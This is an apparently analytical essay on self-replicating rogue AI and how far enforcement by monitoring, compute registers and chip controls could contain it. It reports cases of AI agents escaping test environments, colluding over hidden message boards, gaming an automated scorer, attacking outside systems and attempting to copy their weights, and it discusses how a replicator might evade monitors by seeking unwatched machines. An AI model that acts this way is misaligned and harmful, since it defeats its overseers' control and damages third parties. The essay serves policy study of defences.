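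Air and colleagues quote rental prices of $1 to $2 an hour for a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B, or about $720 to $1,440 a month. For the population to double every month, each copy must earn enough to rent its own machine and one more, roughly $1,400 to $2,900 a month, which is a modest wage in a rich country. If each copy could earn $10,000 a month and spent it all on machines at the higher price, the population would double every 11 days and reach 1,000 in about 107 days. Income per copy would presumably fall as more copies competed for the same work or the same victims. The 300-day window therefore depends on a guess about how much each copy can earn, and a more capable AI could shorten it considerably.

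AISI, which published the trends report, had already tested some of the skills involved. Its benchmark, RepliBench, covers obtaining weights and compute, copying a model onto that compute, and keeping the copy running. Tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing know-your-customer checks, which sellers and banks use to verify customers' identities. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

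Those numbers overstate how close the models were to replicating, because RepliBench tests each skill separately and in simplified form. If the stages were independent, a model that completed each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four in only 13% of attempts. The best models were better at getting money and compute than at installing themselves on that compute and staying there. AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

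Since then, Air and colleagues have combined the break-in and the copying in a single run. METR has also looked for early rogue behaviour inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's summary of the study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, reports that the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust against attempts to shut them down. Robert Wiblin, discussing the same study, explains that agents have a motive to start them because companies train their models to be very aggressive about appearing to have solved a problem, and extra computing power helps with that.

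Company policies have moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's capability thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

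### Small models and the sceptics

Anthropic's study of household devices, published in October 2026, tested whether a replicator could run without powerful servers. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split one of Google's small open-weight models across them. The model ran, but it produced less than half a token (a word or a piece of one) per second, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*.

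In another test, the researchers planted an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The worm had to find the others, copy itself and set up a working model on each. Only GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the task, reaching all eight machines in four out of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. They improved when they left notes for later copies, with success on the set-up task rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Anthropic expects small models to match GLM-5.2 before 2027 if progress continues at its recent pace.

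Such a worm would need a day or more for each copy, and would have little computing power even after it had spread. Stanciuc mentions a criminal network called Kimwolf that took over more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes. Together, they would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Counting infected devices can therefore exaggerate the danger, because a population that is very hard to remove might still have too little computing power to do much thinking. The worm would also send large files between devices that do not normally communicate, which internet providers could notice.

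Several security experts were unimpressed by these experiments. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's own testing software had started the programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines had no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, adding that it still had not shown what the headline claimed. O'Reilly, an expert quoted by Futurism, made a similar point about the planted weaknesses in Palisade's experiment. He said malware had been copying itself for decades, but as far as he knew nobody had done this in the wild with a locally run language model. The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals who use AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking.

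The objections about easy targets are right, and they support a longer window because finding real targets takes time, but they don't cast doubt on the copying itself. The objection that the researchers told the AI to spread is less important for the length of the window, because a criminal could give the same instruction. It does matter for how often outbreaks would start by accident, and the evidence on that is mixed. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights to an outside server in 35 to 80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

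In another Anthropic experiment, three Claude agents received incompatible instructions for rewriting the same software, and none knew at first that the others existed. SecurityWeek reports that each concluded the others were deliberately blocking its work, and that the agents attacked one another with self-replicating malware. The agents did not copy themselves, but they used self-copying programs to try to finish an ordinary programming job.

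### Breaking out is not the same as surviving

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve, so they looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

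The agents were well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest. Defense One (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones.

The group also grew from one agent to over 50 within a few hours, as agents that OpenAI had launched found the message board and joined. This growth therefore doesn't measure a replicator's doubling time. The agents depended on OpenAI's machines to run, and the attack wound down when many of the runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. To survive on their own, the agents would have needed to get a model's weights out of OpenAI, find machines to run it on, and keep those machines after OpenAI and the machines' owners started looking. Sourbut (2026), in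 *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly distinguishes a full escape, which remains hypothetical, from breaking into other systems and breaking out of a test environment, which have both happened.

METR's account is incomplete. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which the team describes as often unreliable. Redwood Research, which also took part, notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued after 13 July. Both activities were outside the investigation's scope.

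These incidents show that AI misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a fourth case from January, which it discovered in August. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

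Even a replicator that doubled only once a month would grow from one copy to 128 in seven months, and three more doublings would take it past 1,000. The comparison is imperfect, because an outbreak on rented or stolen machines would cause unpaid bills and complaints that a brief intrusion does not. But Anthropic had complete transcripts of what its models did, and nobody would have those for a replicator running on someone else's computers.

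## How much has to be watched, and how many false alarms follow

How many computers have to be watched depends on what counts as failure. Enforcers have to cover almost every machine if one escaped replicator is enough for disaster, but they can leave quite a lot of machines unwatched if they only have to stop outbreaks from growing.

### If one escape is too many

Suppose that n replicators start up in a year and that the enforcers miss each one with probability q. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all of them is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one escapes is

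1 − (1 − q)^n

For small risks this is roughly n × q. With 1,000 attempts a year, the results are as follows.

| Chance of missing each attempt | Chance of at least one escape in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

Even if monitoring caught 99% of rogue replicators, at least one would almost certainly escape. To keep the annual risk of an escape to 1%, monitoring could miss only about 1 in 100,000, and the risk would still add up to nearly 10% over a decade.

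This gives a figure for coverage if we assume that replicators start on random machines and that any replicator on an unwatched machine escapes. The unwatched share then cannot exceed 1 in 100,000, so if there are 10 million usable machines, enforcers can leave only 100 unwatched. A rare offence can therefore lead to watching everywhere, because enforcers have no clue where to look and a miss does too much harm for them to rely on spot checks.

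The figure of 1,000 attempts is only an illustration. With ten attempts a year, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would give the same 1% risk. Halving the number of attempts therefore reduces the risk about as much as halving the miss rate, and better security at AI companies could reduce the number of attempts without anyone monitoring home computers.

The misses may not be independent either. Monitors might catch every replicator in 99 years out of 100 but miss all of them in the remaining year because of a blind spot. They would still miss 1% of attempts on average, but the annual chance of an escape would be 1%, rather than the 99.996% that follows from independent misses. However, a thousand replicators would escape in the bad year, and anyone who discovered a lasting blind spot could use it repeatedly.

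The weakest assumption is that any replicator the enforcers miss has escaped. A replicator missed on its first machine is still only one copy. It has to make more copies to become dangerous, and each new copy gives the enforcers another chance to detect it.

### Stopping growth instead of every copy

Epidemiologists try to lower a disease's reproduction number, without expecting to prevent every infection. For AI replicators, this is the average number of copies that one copy makes before someone removes it. If the number is below one, the population shrinks.

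Let R0 be the reproduction number without any enforcers, when a copy stops only because its owner wipes the machine, say, or the rent runs out. Suppose that a new copy lands on a watched machine with probability c, the coverage, and that the enforcers remove a copy on a watched machine before it can multiply with probability e. A share c × e of all copies then has no descendants, and the reproduction number falls to

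R = R0 × (1 − c × e)

This is below one if

c × e > 1 − 1/R0

If R0 is 5, the enforcers have to remove more than 80% of copies in time. If they succeed with 90% of the copies they can see, they need coverage of about 89%. If they succeed with only 75%, even complete coverage is not enough.

This standard is much more lenient than the earlier one. Perfect removal at 80% coverage would be just on the threshold, and it would leave two million of the 10 million machines unwatched, compared with 100 under the earlier standard. The number of attempts also matters much less. Below the threshold, an outbreak produces 1/(1 − R) copies on average, counting the first, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. A thousand attempts a year would mean a thousand small outbreaks to clean up, none of which would keep growing. The average rises steeply near the threshold, reaching 100 copies at an R of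 0.99, so sensible enforcers would aim well below it.

R0 varies with how fast a replicator copies itself and how long each copy survives. Suppose a copy survives for ten days, the median time companies take to notice an intruder. At the 53-minute doubling time in Palisade's simulator, and with no shortage of machines, it would make about 188 further copies, and the enforcers would have to stop 99.5% of copies in time. At a doubling time of three days, it would make 2.3 copies, and stopping 57% would be enough. At a doubling time of a month, it would make 0.23, so the population would shrink even without special enforcers. The epidemic reply is therefore convincing for slow replicators, but stopping very fast ones would still require nearly total coverage.

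### How smallpox ended

Estimates of R0 for smallpox are usually between about 3.5 and 6, which means that roughly 70 to 83% of people had to be immune to stop it from spreading. The World Health Organization's intensified eradication programme, which began in 1967, originally aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of people in the affected countries.

In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, the American epidemiologist William Foege did not have enough smallpox vaccine for everyone, so his team asked for reports of cases, went to each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. Transmission stopped even though many people in the region had never been vaccinated. Tracing cases and vaccinating their contacts then became the core of the programme elsewhere, though mass vaccination continued in many places and made outbreaks easier to contain. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

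The ring method made vaccination selective, but health workers still had to look for cases nearly everywhere. In India in the 1970s, they went from house to house through most of the country, visiting around 100 million households in a single round. In that sense smallpox supports the surveillance argument, but the visits collected very little information. Health workers showed people a picture of the rash and asked whether they had seen anyone with it. They did not have to keep watching the household afterwards.

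Smallpox was also unusually easy to contain. The rash was hard to miss, people were rarely infectious before they felt ill, and about two weeks passed between one case and the next. The vaccine often worked even a few days after exposure. A replicator could copy itself within an hour of arriving and give the machine's owner no sign that anything was wrong. Contacts might be easier to trace among computers than among people, though, because network records can show which machines an infected one has communicated with.

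### Simulated quarantines for computer worms

Computer worms are a closer comparison than smallpox. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines. Every infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second. Defenders could either blacklist known infected machines, blocking all their traffic, or filter content, blocking any traffic that contained a piece of data characteristic of the worm.

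The simulations measured the outcome after 24 hours and used nearly the worst of at least 100 runs, because luck matters a lot early in an outbreak. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average but 80% in an unlucky run, so a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

If every machine took part in the defence, blacklisting kept infections below 1% as long as the defenders reacted within 20 minutes. They had that long because an infected machine, making ten attempts a second, takes about 20 minutes on average to hit a vulnerable one. If the defenders block it sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average and the outbreak dies out. Otherwise, the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine. With content filtering, the defenders had two hours to react, because identifying the worm once was enough to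 block all its copies.

Faster worms left much less time. To hold a worm that made 100 attempts a second to 10% of machines, defenders had to start blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to start within about two minutes.

Moore and colleagues then considered what happens when only some networks take part. When three-quarters of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, the Code Red worm still infected over a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by the largest internet providers worked far better, because other networks' traffic passes through them. When the 40 largest providers filtered traffic with a two-hour reaction time, infections stayed under 5%.

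The 100 largest networks made up less than 1% of the 11,582 on the internet at the time, yet they lay on 99.7% of the paths between networks and 98.9% of the paths between individual machines. Defenders could therefore cover nearly all traffic without covering nearly all computers. But a worm making 100 attempts a second still reached 18% of vulnerable machines through the few paths that avoided the 100 networks, however quickly the defenders reacted.

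Moore and colleagues were also sceptical of earlier research which found that limited defences could contain computer viruses below a critical rate of infection. Those viruses needed people to pass them on, whereas worms spread many orders of magnitude faster and people still clean up at about the same speed. During the real Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days for most infected machines to get the security fix, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks.

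Current replicators take 30 to 60 minutes per copy, which is slower than these worms, so a defence that blacklisted infected machines within a few minutes could outpace them. However, the simulated defenders had the important advantage of detecting every infection after a fixed delay and never blocking an uninfected machine by mistake. Moore and colleagues note that filtering would lose its advantage over blacklisting if a worm kept changing its form. An AI that can rewrite its own code might do this, though it would have more trouble disguising the size of its weights.

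### The machines nobody watches

The threshold formula assumes that copies land on machines at random. Unlike smallpox, which could not avoid vaccinated people, a capable replicator might deliberately avoid watched machines.

If enforcers watch 99% of the same 10 million usable machines, 100,000 remain unwatched. In this example, R0 is 5 and the enforcers remove every copy on a watched machine before it multiplies. If copies land at random, only one in 100 survives to make more, and the outbreak ends almost immediately. But if a replicator can send more than one in five of its copies to unwatched machines, the reproduction number stays above one and the population grows until it runs short of those machines. Raising coverage to 99.9% would not by itself stop this growth, but it would lower the ceiling from 100,000 machines to 10,000.

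The replicator would first have to find out which machines are unwatched. If it tried machines at random, it would try about 100 for every unwatched one it found, and 99 of those attempts could expose it. Enforcers could make unwatched machines harder to find by keeping secret which machines they watch and changing the selection often. Secrecy helps less if the gaps are in predictable places, such as a country that refuses to take part or a type of cheap device that nobody monitors. Real gaps would probably be predictable, since they would depend on politics and cost.

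Unwatched machines matter, then, only if they could sustain serious harm, and their number alone is a poor guide to whether they could. If the 100,000 machines were all hijacked TV boxes like those in the Kimwolf network, they would have about as much computing power as two H100 chips. With an H100 in each, they would match the larger of Barnett's two figures for training a frontier model. Enforcers who measure coverage by computing power could start with the most powerful machines and might safely ignore most of the weak ones.

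*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar case for leaving home computers alone. It defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. According to Plan A, training one frontier model would require linking an estimated 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and the essay argues that not even the Chinese government could do this secretly. But a replicator only has to run a model, not train one, so the estimate is much less reassuring about replicators hiding on home computers than about secret training there.

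Even if only weak computers were left unwatched, replicators could survive on them and spread again later. Early twentieth-century campaigns to eradicate yellow fever failed partly because the virus also lives in monkeys and can return from them to people. Smallpox, which was eradicated, had no animal reservoir. A replicator confined to 100,000 weak devices might do little damage, but it could keep trying to break into better machines for years, so enforcers would have to keep watching those machines.

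### A million false alarms a day

Enforcers also have to tell replicators apart from harmless programs on the machines they do watch. As a hypothetical example, suppose their monitors examine a billion computing jobs a day, 10 of which belong to rogue replicators. Suppose also that the monitors flag 99% of the rogue jobs and wrongly flag one harmless job in a thousand. On an average day, they would flag 9.9 rogue jobs and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flag in 100,000 would be correct.

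Harmless jobs outnumber rogue ones by 100 million to one, so a monitor this accurate would be far less useful than if rogue jobs were common. For even half of its flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100 million.

If each flag took a person five minutes to check, one day's flags would take more than 10,000 reviewers a full working day. To stop fast replicators, the enforcers would have to disconnect machines before anyone checked the flags, so a company that ran 1,000 harmless jobs a day would lose about one of them a day.

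The number of false alarms enforcers must accept depends on whether they have to prevent every escape or only stop replicators from growing in number. They can usually make a monitor less sensitive, so that it raises fewer false alarms but misses more replicators. If they have to prevent every escape, they need to make it more sensitive instead, because even a monitor that detects 99% of replicators misses 1 in 100, far more than the 1 in 100,000 required. If they only have to stop growth and R0 is 5, they can let 15% of copies through and flag only the clearer cases. How many false alarms this avoids depends on how different replicators look from ordinary jobs.

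A second check would help enormously. Suppose that it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| Checks a job must fail | Rogue jobs flagged per day | Harmless jobs flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 |

Three mediocre checks together would be excellent, but only if their mistakes are independent. A machine whose graphics chips run at full power all night might be hosting a replicator, or a student might be using it to train a model for a thesis. Measuring the chips again would not show which. It would help to know that a university owns the machine and is paying the bill, and that the student had emailed a supervisor about the project.

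This is why false alarms lead enforcers to want linked data on owners, messages and payments. Even if they have no interest in anyone's private life, records from a different source help them far more than another look at the same machine. They do not know in advance whose job the monitors will flag, so somebody has to keep these records on everyone.

Universities and banks could keep their own records and answer questions only about flagged jobs, which would be less intrusive than handing all the records to the enforcers. But a million flags a day would mean 365 million questions a year, nearly all about innocent people. Some independent checks would need no personal data. For example, the enforcers could check whether the same program had just appeared on another machine, since a replicator has to copy itself and a thesis project usually does not. More evidence of this kind from machines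 would weaken the case for reading messages.

### Pressure after a miss

Choosing the threshold is also political, because a missed case can become a national tragedy while most false alarms never make the news. One example is a mass shooting in Canada. That case involved a person's chatbot conversations and had nothing to do with replicators, but the chatbot company faced the same problem of finding a few dangerous cases among hundreds of millions of harmless ones.

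On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's vice-president for global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then examined it, but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral to the police (O'Leary, 2026). The miss therefore came from the threshold for referral, since the monitoring had found the account.

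OpenAI's new criteria are looser and allow for the possibility that someone is about to commit violence even if they haven't mentioned a target, method or time to ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under these criteria. She said the change was made "several months ago", which suggests that it came before the attack. Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date of the change.

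The demands that followed the Tumbler Ridge shooting were clearly reactions to it. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether to refer it to the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said AI companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds and called for a national minimum standard (CP24, 2026). In September the province sued OpenAI in California. The suit accuses the company of failing to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The province's attorney general also asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI companies accountable, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

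The case also produced pressure to link data. The attacker opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI found it only after the police released her name. The company promised to get better at recognising banned users who return, which requires linking accounts to the people behind them. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that the police knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and the firearms in her home, while OpenAI had only her chats. Together, these facts might have caused more alarm than they did separately. The same reasoning would lead AI enforcers to ask for ownership and payment records.

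CIGI also warns that a legal duty to report would encourage companies to send the police large numbers of ambiguous cases out of caution. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the company reported just one user in 100,000 each week, the police would have more than 9,000 people a week to look into. Such volumes are plausible, since OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child safety in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

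False alarms of this kind can do harm. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a legal article that supports mandatory reporting, acknowledges that police might visit people who have broken no law, and that a startled person's reaction could lead to serious injury. It proposes that experts screen the reports first, which would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. It also concedes that such a law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it is unclear whether there is a credible threat of imminent harm.

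Judging the looser threshold fairly requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. The threshold looks obviously right in hindsight because everyone now knows that this flag was correct.

Canada's federal government has so far resisted some of the pressure. In June 2026 it introduced an online safety bill, C-34. The law professor Michael Geist had argued that forcing AI companies to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage them to spy on their users. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, notes that the bill contains no such duty. Instead, companies would have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, if they have any, and how many notifications they make. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, chatbots would also have to interrupt the conversation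 and direct the user to a crisis service. A review after five years would consider whether to make reporting to the police compulsory.

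## Watching compute, from data centres to home computers

Enforcers who cannot watch everything would probably start with compute. Model weights are easy to copy and research ideas spread even more easily, but a replicator cannot run without chips. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as necessary for frontier AI, easy to measure and concentrated in a few companies.

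A few companies, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The largest data centres are hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained about $7 billion of hardware and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If growth continues at its recent pace, the most powerful one in June 2030 will have two million chips and need nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

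Even the total number of AI chips is small enough to register. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a think-tank paper on export controls, estimates that by the end of 2025 the United States had 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) and China had 4.6 million. A register of all of them would have about 19 million entries, while American states already register more than 280 million road vehicles.

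### Keeping track of a chip

A chip register would list who owns each chip and where it is. Factories would report every chip they made, and owners would report every sale. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to run such a register, aims to identify everyone who could train a highly capable model and then check that they use their chips safely. It builds on a scheme in which AI chips save occasional snapshots of their work, and developers later show that the snapshots come from a training run that followed the rules. Without a register, a developer could present honest snapshots from one cluster and hide another cluster.

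Someone also has to check that the chips are at their registered locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to do this. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, but only if the owners let them in. Alternatively, the chips could transmit proof of their location.

One remote method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. A check from a server in Singapore could therefore show that a chip had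 not gone to Shanghai, though not which warehouse in Singapore it was in. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key. A smuggler could also leave the chip offline, so inspectors would have to investigate any chip that stopped responding.

Remote halting lets the authorities act on what they find. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* describes chips that need authorisation before they operate. Such a chip might need a new digital permit every 30 days and stop working when the permit ran out. This would eventually disable a stolen chip even if nobody knew where it was. But expiring permits would be far too slow to stop a replicator that reaches 1,000 copies in nine hours. That would require a signal that halts chips at once, and anyone who stole the keys to it could switch off a large part of a country's AI.

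Hardware can also restrict what people do with their chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes limits on how many chips an owner can link together, which would prevent very large training runs.

Much of this technology does not exist yet in a form that rival governments would trust. Still, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that countries could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would require large investments in new verification equipment.

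### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for using these tools is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan's six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, want to delay superintelligence to 2040. They are mainly worried about a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, so they designed the plan to stop either country from secretly training dangerous AI.

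The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how the two countries would get hold of the chips. They would first tell the few chip factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure. They would then look for existing chips, most of which are in enormous data centres. They would find most of the others through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The authors estimate that this would locate 98.5% of all AI chips.

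The chips would then move to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country's auditors could inspect the other's operations. Monitoring equipment, which would take one or two years to develop, would show what the chips were doing. Eventually the chips would also carry cryptographic software that let either government halt them at any time. Until then, the plan would rely on cruder kill switches.

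The authors assume that the other country has hidden the remaining 1.5% and is using it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that the country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. The deal can therefore work despite some cheating, as long as the world uses that time well.

Plan A would also make it harder for AI to escape. Alexander writes that visitors and staff would be searched for USB drives, that AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything the models did, and that sending a model's weights out over the network would take decades. Sending a one-terabyte model over 20 years would mean sending about 1,600 bytes a second, or fewer than 300 words of text. A data centre with millions of customers sends out much more than that, so slow connections alone would not be enough, and the operators would presumably also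 have to check outgoing text for hidden pieces of the weights. If an AI escaped anyway, the authorities would be ready to trade with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy.

These precautions should reduce the number of replicators that start, but they do little about those built from models that anyone can already download.

### Training a model and running one

Plan A can leave home computers alone for now because training a frontier model on them would take an estimated 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander's defence of the plan, explains that small chips are inefficient at this work because they have little memory and lose time waiting for one another. The largest training run so far on chips in scattered places reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with specialised AI chips. If production of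 consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, the authors would cap it with tradable permits, have companies redesign consumer chips so they could not train AI, or both. At present growth rates, that point would come in the mid-2030s.

These thresholds are nearly irrelevant to a replicator, which only has to run a model that somebody else has trained. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that spread across four countries in Palisade's experiment, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, so the model and its working data fit on a single H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressing each parameter to half a byte lowers the model's quality somewhat but shrinks it to 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card.

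By Barnett's figures, a frontier training run uses 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A monitoring system that reliably finds such runs would have to detect activity at least 10,000 times smaller to find a single copy of Qwen3.6-27B. At that scale, the physical signs that reveal large data centres disappear. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, less than many microwave ovens.

Some controls that work well against secret training would not affect a replicator at all.

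| Control | Secret frontier training | Replicator on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | Makes it hard to hide | Misses any copy outside a large cluster |
| Limit on linking chips | Prevents it | No effect |
| Proof that chips run models but do not train them | Exposes it | No effect |
| Proof of which model a chip is running | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Remote halting | Stops it once somebody finds it | Stops it if that chip has the feature |

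The third control is the clearest example. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that a data centre might one day be able to prove. One is that its chips are only running models, not training them. A data centre full of replicators could truthfully prove this. Another is that the chips are running a specific model that has passed certain tests, which a data centre full of unapproved copies could not prove. Enforcers looking for replicators therefore need to know which model each chip is running, for single chips as well as large clusters.

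The 98.5% figure is also less reassuring about replicators than about training. If it applied to the chips that CSIS counted, about 280,000 would remain hidden. The authors estimate that a country would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden share. A replicator doesn't need that development time, and those chips could run at least 280,000 copies of a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B. However, a government hiding chips from a rival would probably guard them well, so a replicator would not automatically get them.

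The machines that Plan A does not count are a bigger problem. Suppose enforcers cover 98.5% of AI chips and remove 90% of the copies they can see before those copies multiply, and suppose copies land on machines at random. If replicators could run only on AI chips, the enforcers could contain any replicator with an R0 below about 8.8. If copies could also run on unwatched home and office computers, and there were as many of these as AI chips, coverage would fall to 49% and the same enforcers could contain only replicators with an R0 below 1.8.

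The assumption of equal numbers may well understate the number of home computers. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards for desktop computers every year, although many have too little memory. But home computers make poor hosts because they are slower than AI chips, their owners turn them off, and their internet connections take hours to upload a large model. These weaknesses lower R0 and limit how much damage a given number of copies could do. Leaving home computers alone may be reasonable if replicators need data-centre chips to do serious harm, but this becomes harder to defend as models that fit on a gaming card become more capable.

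### A threshold that keeps falling

The hardware needed for a given level of capability shrinks every year. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that AI algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. If this continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, 1,200 in four and 140 in six. Better chips would reduce these numbers further. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but while it does, a register that covers only large clusters would miss more of the clusters able to train such a model each year unless its threshold kept falling.

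The same improvements apply to consumer hardware. If efficiency tripled every year there too, then in three years, training a model as capable as today's frontier models would take only 0.2 to 0.4% of the world's phones and computers. Researchers are also getting better at training on scattered machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes one combination of methods that reduces the load on network connections a hundredfold, and another that splits a model between machines so that graphics cards with little memory can be used.

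Alexander accepts that this sets a deadline for Plan A. Once somebody can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, neither country can be sure that the other is not hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The plan is meant to secure what is needed from the deal before then. He thinks cheap measures could slow progress toward that point, but stopping it might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown in economic growth.

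A single gaming card costing about $2,500 can already run open-weight models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, summarised by the Longterm Wiki. If a frontier model proved able to replicate dangerously, similar abilities might reach gaming computers within about a year. But Epoch AI compared the models using tests of knowledge and reasoning and users' ratings of chatbots, which may be a poor guide to whether a small model could carry out a long sequence of hacking tasks.

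Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would slow this trend, since much of it depends on companies releasing ever better weights. But the ban begins only after 2030, and nobody would look for models that people already had. In July 2026 Alexander expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. The US government had been worried enough about Fable to ban it temporarily, and Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public. On that timetable, anyone could download an equally capable model about three years before the ban. The ban would keep freely available models at whatever level of ability they had reached by 2030, which could already be high enough for a dangerous replicator.

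Alexander thinks open-weight models might disappear anyway, because a company is unlikely to spend $10 billion on training one and then give it away. Plan A would partly replace them by making companies publish their research. Anyone with enough compute could then build a comparable model, which would spread power more widely. Publication would also give everyone any efficient new algorithm, including people who want to train AI in secret.

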